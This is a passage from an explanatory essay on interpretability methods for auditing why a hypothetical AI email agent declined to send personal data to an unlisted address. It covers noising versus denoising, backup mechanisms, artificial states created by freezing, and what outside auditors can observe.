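The first row of this table matters for agent C. If the agent discarded the address rule's result whenever it had already found personal data, the log and all five test results would look the same. The auditor would have to examine the later step where the agent combines the two results.

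If the agent writes out its reasoning, the tester should restart it on the edited file, or use repeated deletion, so that the bank details don't remain in its earlier sentences.

### Adding a reason instead of removing it

Researchers who study neural networks call the two directions of testing *noising* and *denoising*. In noising, they take a run that shows the behaviour and replace part of it with a value from a run that doesn't. In denoising, they take the run that lacks the behaviour and restore one part using its value from the run that shows it.

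*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the results differ. Suppose two components feed a third, which acts if *either* is on. Noising one has no effect because the other is still on, but denoising one is enough to restore the behaviour. If the third component needs *both*, noising either one stops it and denoising either one does nothing. An agent that declines only when a file contains personal data *and* the address is unlisted works the second way. Adding personal data to a harmless request would not make it decline, which would wrongly suggest that the data was irrelevant.

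Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine noising and denoising to sort the connections in a network. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate, where each input contributes a separate amount, if both do. The two tests need comparable thresholds, or some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function.

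An OR gate reveals that a backup exists, but not whether it was idle. The arithmetic for the email agents shows why. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of noising a component equals the effect of denoising it plus an *interaction*, which measures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Applied to the data and the address rule, the interaction is

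I = Y(both) − Y(data only) − Y(rule only) + Y(neither),

where Y is the rate of refusal. The table of test results gives these values:

- Agent A: 0.97 − 0.96 − 0.95 + 0.08 = −0.86
- Agent B: 0.97 − 0.10 − 0.96 + 0.08 = −0.01
- Agent C: 0.97 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.08 = −0.85

For agent A, adding the data to a request with neither reason raises refusals by 0.88, while removing it from the original request lowers them by only 0.02. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −0.86. A large negative interaction is a useful sign that the removal test will fail, but it is almost the same for agents A and C. Adding the address rule to the request with neither reason also raises agent A's refusals, from 0.08 to 0.95, although that rule did nothing in the original run.

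Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's name task. One of the main name movers had an effect on the margin of 2.575 under denoising but only 0.294 under noising, with an interaction of −2.281. It ranked first of the network's 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising. But denoising underrated other heads, giving low ranks to most of those that help detect the repeated name, which contribute mainly when other heads are active.

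A negative interaction with the rest of the network also doesn't identify which component a backup replaces. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the known backup heads had negative interactions, but their effects hardly changed when the main name movers were removed. Another backup had a small interaction overall, and only removing groups of heads revealed that its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers.

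### When freezing creates an artificial state

Agent A always applies its address rule when it finds no personal data, so removing the data while holding the rule idle creates a situation the agent never reaches on its own. This is harmless if the agent is an ordinary program with two separate rules. In a neural network, the unusual combination might trigger some other process, and the drop to 0.10 might then provide no evidence about the original refusal.

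Interventions in interpretability research commonly produce internal states outside a network's normal distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three popular intervention methods and found that all of them did this. In their example, a network's normal states fill a circle of radius r. A researcher who combines the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can create a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any normal state.

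Some of these departures don't matter, because they don't affect later layers. Others activate a hidden pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which can produce the output the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues add that the harm depends on the claim. An unusual pathway may be acceptable if an auditor claims only that some internal change *can* make the agent decline, but it is a serious problem if the claim is about how the agent declined in an ordinary run.

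In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how well researchers can detect the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. Liu and Chen then intervened on the models and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

Measuring how far an altered state lay from normal ones did not help. When the models chose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to look *more* normal than those that worked properly. Liu and Chen's method restricts later neurons to the ranges they occupy in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 1.00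 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version did better in only some of these cases.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron was within its normal range but the combination was abnormal. Liu and Chen also warn that restricting later neurons can cause other components to compensate, so a test of whether freezing is safe can itself trigger self-repair.

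An auditor can still make an artificial result less likely. Holding the rule at its recorded value avoids the uncontrolled doses that Ahmad and colleagues found in ordinary ablations. If the auditor freezes the rule but leaves the data in place, agent A should still decline in 97% of runs. If the auditor instead freezes an unrelated component and removes the data, the rate should stay near 95%. The auditor can also compare the frozen run with ordinary requests to send harmless files to approved addresses, where the rule is naturally idle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control interventions on unrelated states, and treats a pattern of results that holds on new examples as stronger evidence than any single intervention.

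### Backups nobody suspected

An auditor can freeze only the backups on their list. The last test in the email example can show that something is missing from the list, but not what it is. The missing backup is hard to find in the network because a fully dormant backup can look like an irrelevant component until the main component is gone, as Gong and colleagues proved.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the list grows.

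| Number of tests | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each candidate alone | 10 | 20 |
| Remove each pair | 45 | 190 |
| Remove every possible group | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Leave, remove or freeze each candidate in every combination | 59,049 | 3,486,784,401 |

If each test takes 100 runs of one second, testing the removal of every possible group of 10 candidates takes about 28 hours. With 20 candidates, it takes more than three years. Running tests in parallel helps, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can be grouped in more than 10⁴³ ways.

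Extrapolating from tests on small groups to larger ones is risky. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads that make up the known circuit for the name task, the margin fell by about 4.8. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other heads pushed towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It builds up a group one component at a time, which saves a lot of work but can miss components that matter only together.

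Good records are a much safer way to reduce the number of tests. If a log shows that only 3 of 20 written rules fired, the auditor can keep the other 17 from firing and test the seven possible combinations of the three that did. This rarely works inside a neural network, where most components are active to some degree on every input.

### Does freezing assume the answer?

To hold the address rule fixed, the auditor has to treat it as separate from the mechanism that produced the refusal. Treating the whole agent as the mechanism would reverse the verdict, as it would in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Holding the rule fixed may therefore seem circular, because the auditor appears to settle whether the data mattered by deciding in advance what belongs to the mechanism.

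The decision to separate the address rule from the rest of the agent doesn't determine the result. The auditor makes the same separation in all three agents, yet the freezing test gives 0.10 for agent A, 0.96 for agent B and 0.95 for agent C. The results differ because the rule was idle in agent A and fired in the other two. The auditor uses the original run to establish whether the rule fired, so they cannot choose whichever value would make the data look important. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition of causation has the same safeguard, because it allows variables to be frozen only at their actual values.

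The objection is right that the test depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the record of the original run is correct. Agents A and C decline at almost the same rates in every test that doesn't use the record, so only the record distinguishes them. If a faulty log listed agent C's address rule as idle, the auditor would hold the rule idle, remove the data, see the refusal rate drop to about 0.08, and mistake agent C for agent A.

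The auditor also assumes that the address rule is a separate part of the system. If the same attention heads detect bank details and check addresses, freezing them also freezes part of the response to the data. Agent A might then keep declining after the tester removes the data, which would make it look like agent C. The auditor can check beforehand whether the rule is separate. Changing the address from approved to unlisted in files without personal data should activate the supposed rule, but replacing bank details with a passport number in files with personal data should not.

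These checks don't depend on the verdict about the original refusal, so the reasoning isn't circular. But they may fail, and some networks may have no separable address rule to freeze. An auditor should then report that the agent responded to the data and the address together, without claiming to know which was operative.

### How much an auditor can see

An outsider who sees only the agent's answers can still edit the file and the address. Approving the address substitutes for disabling the rule, although it may also make the agent more trusting in other ways. If it has no such side effects, the outsider can reproduce every row of the test results except the one that requires freezing. Those rows are enough to identify agent B, because the data alone rarely makes it decline, but not to tell agents A and C apart.

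The timing, wording and probability of an agent's answers may help identify the operative reason. Suppose looking up an address takes 0.7 seconds. Agent A does this only when the data is missing, so removing the data slows it down. Agent C looks up the address every time, so its speed doesn't change. A busy server could also slow agent A down, so the tester should compare many runs and include harmless edits of a similar length. The wording may also change, from mentioning bank details to mentioning the address, but the reason an agent states may not be the one that moved it. If the interface shows probabilities, a small drop in the probability of declining could reveal an influence that can't be seen in the answers, though agents A and C might both show such a drop.

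The company that runs the agent is often in a better position than an outsider, even if it can't see inside the model, because it can read the log of files the agent opened and edit the agent's instructions. If the log shows that agent A never consulted the address list, deleting the address rule from the instructions has nearly the same effect as freezing it idle. This is why agent A's rate is 0.10 when the tester freezes the rule and 0.08 when the tester disables it. The method doesn't work for a habit the model learned in training, because the instructions contain no line to delete and the log may contain no entry for it.

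Researchers with full access to a network can use all five checks. Mueller points out that they can read and change every value in it, which scientists studying people or economies can't do. They still have to work out which values make up a rule, and they need enough information to reproduce the original run. If the company kept only the final answer and has since replaced the model, researchers can't tell from the new model whether the old one's address rule fired.
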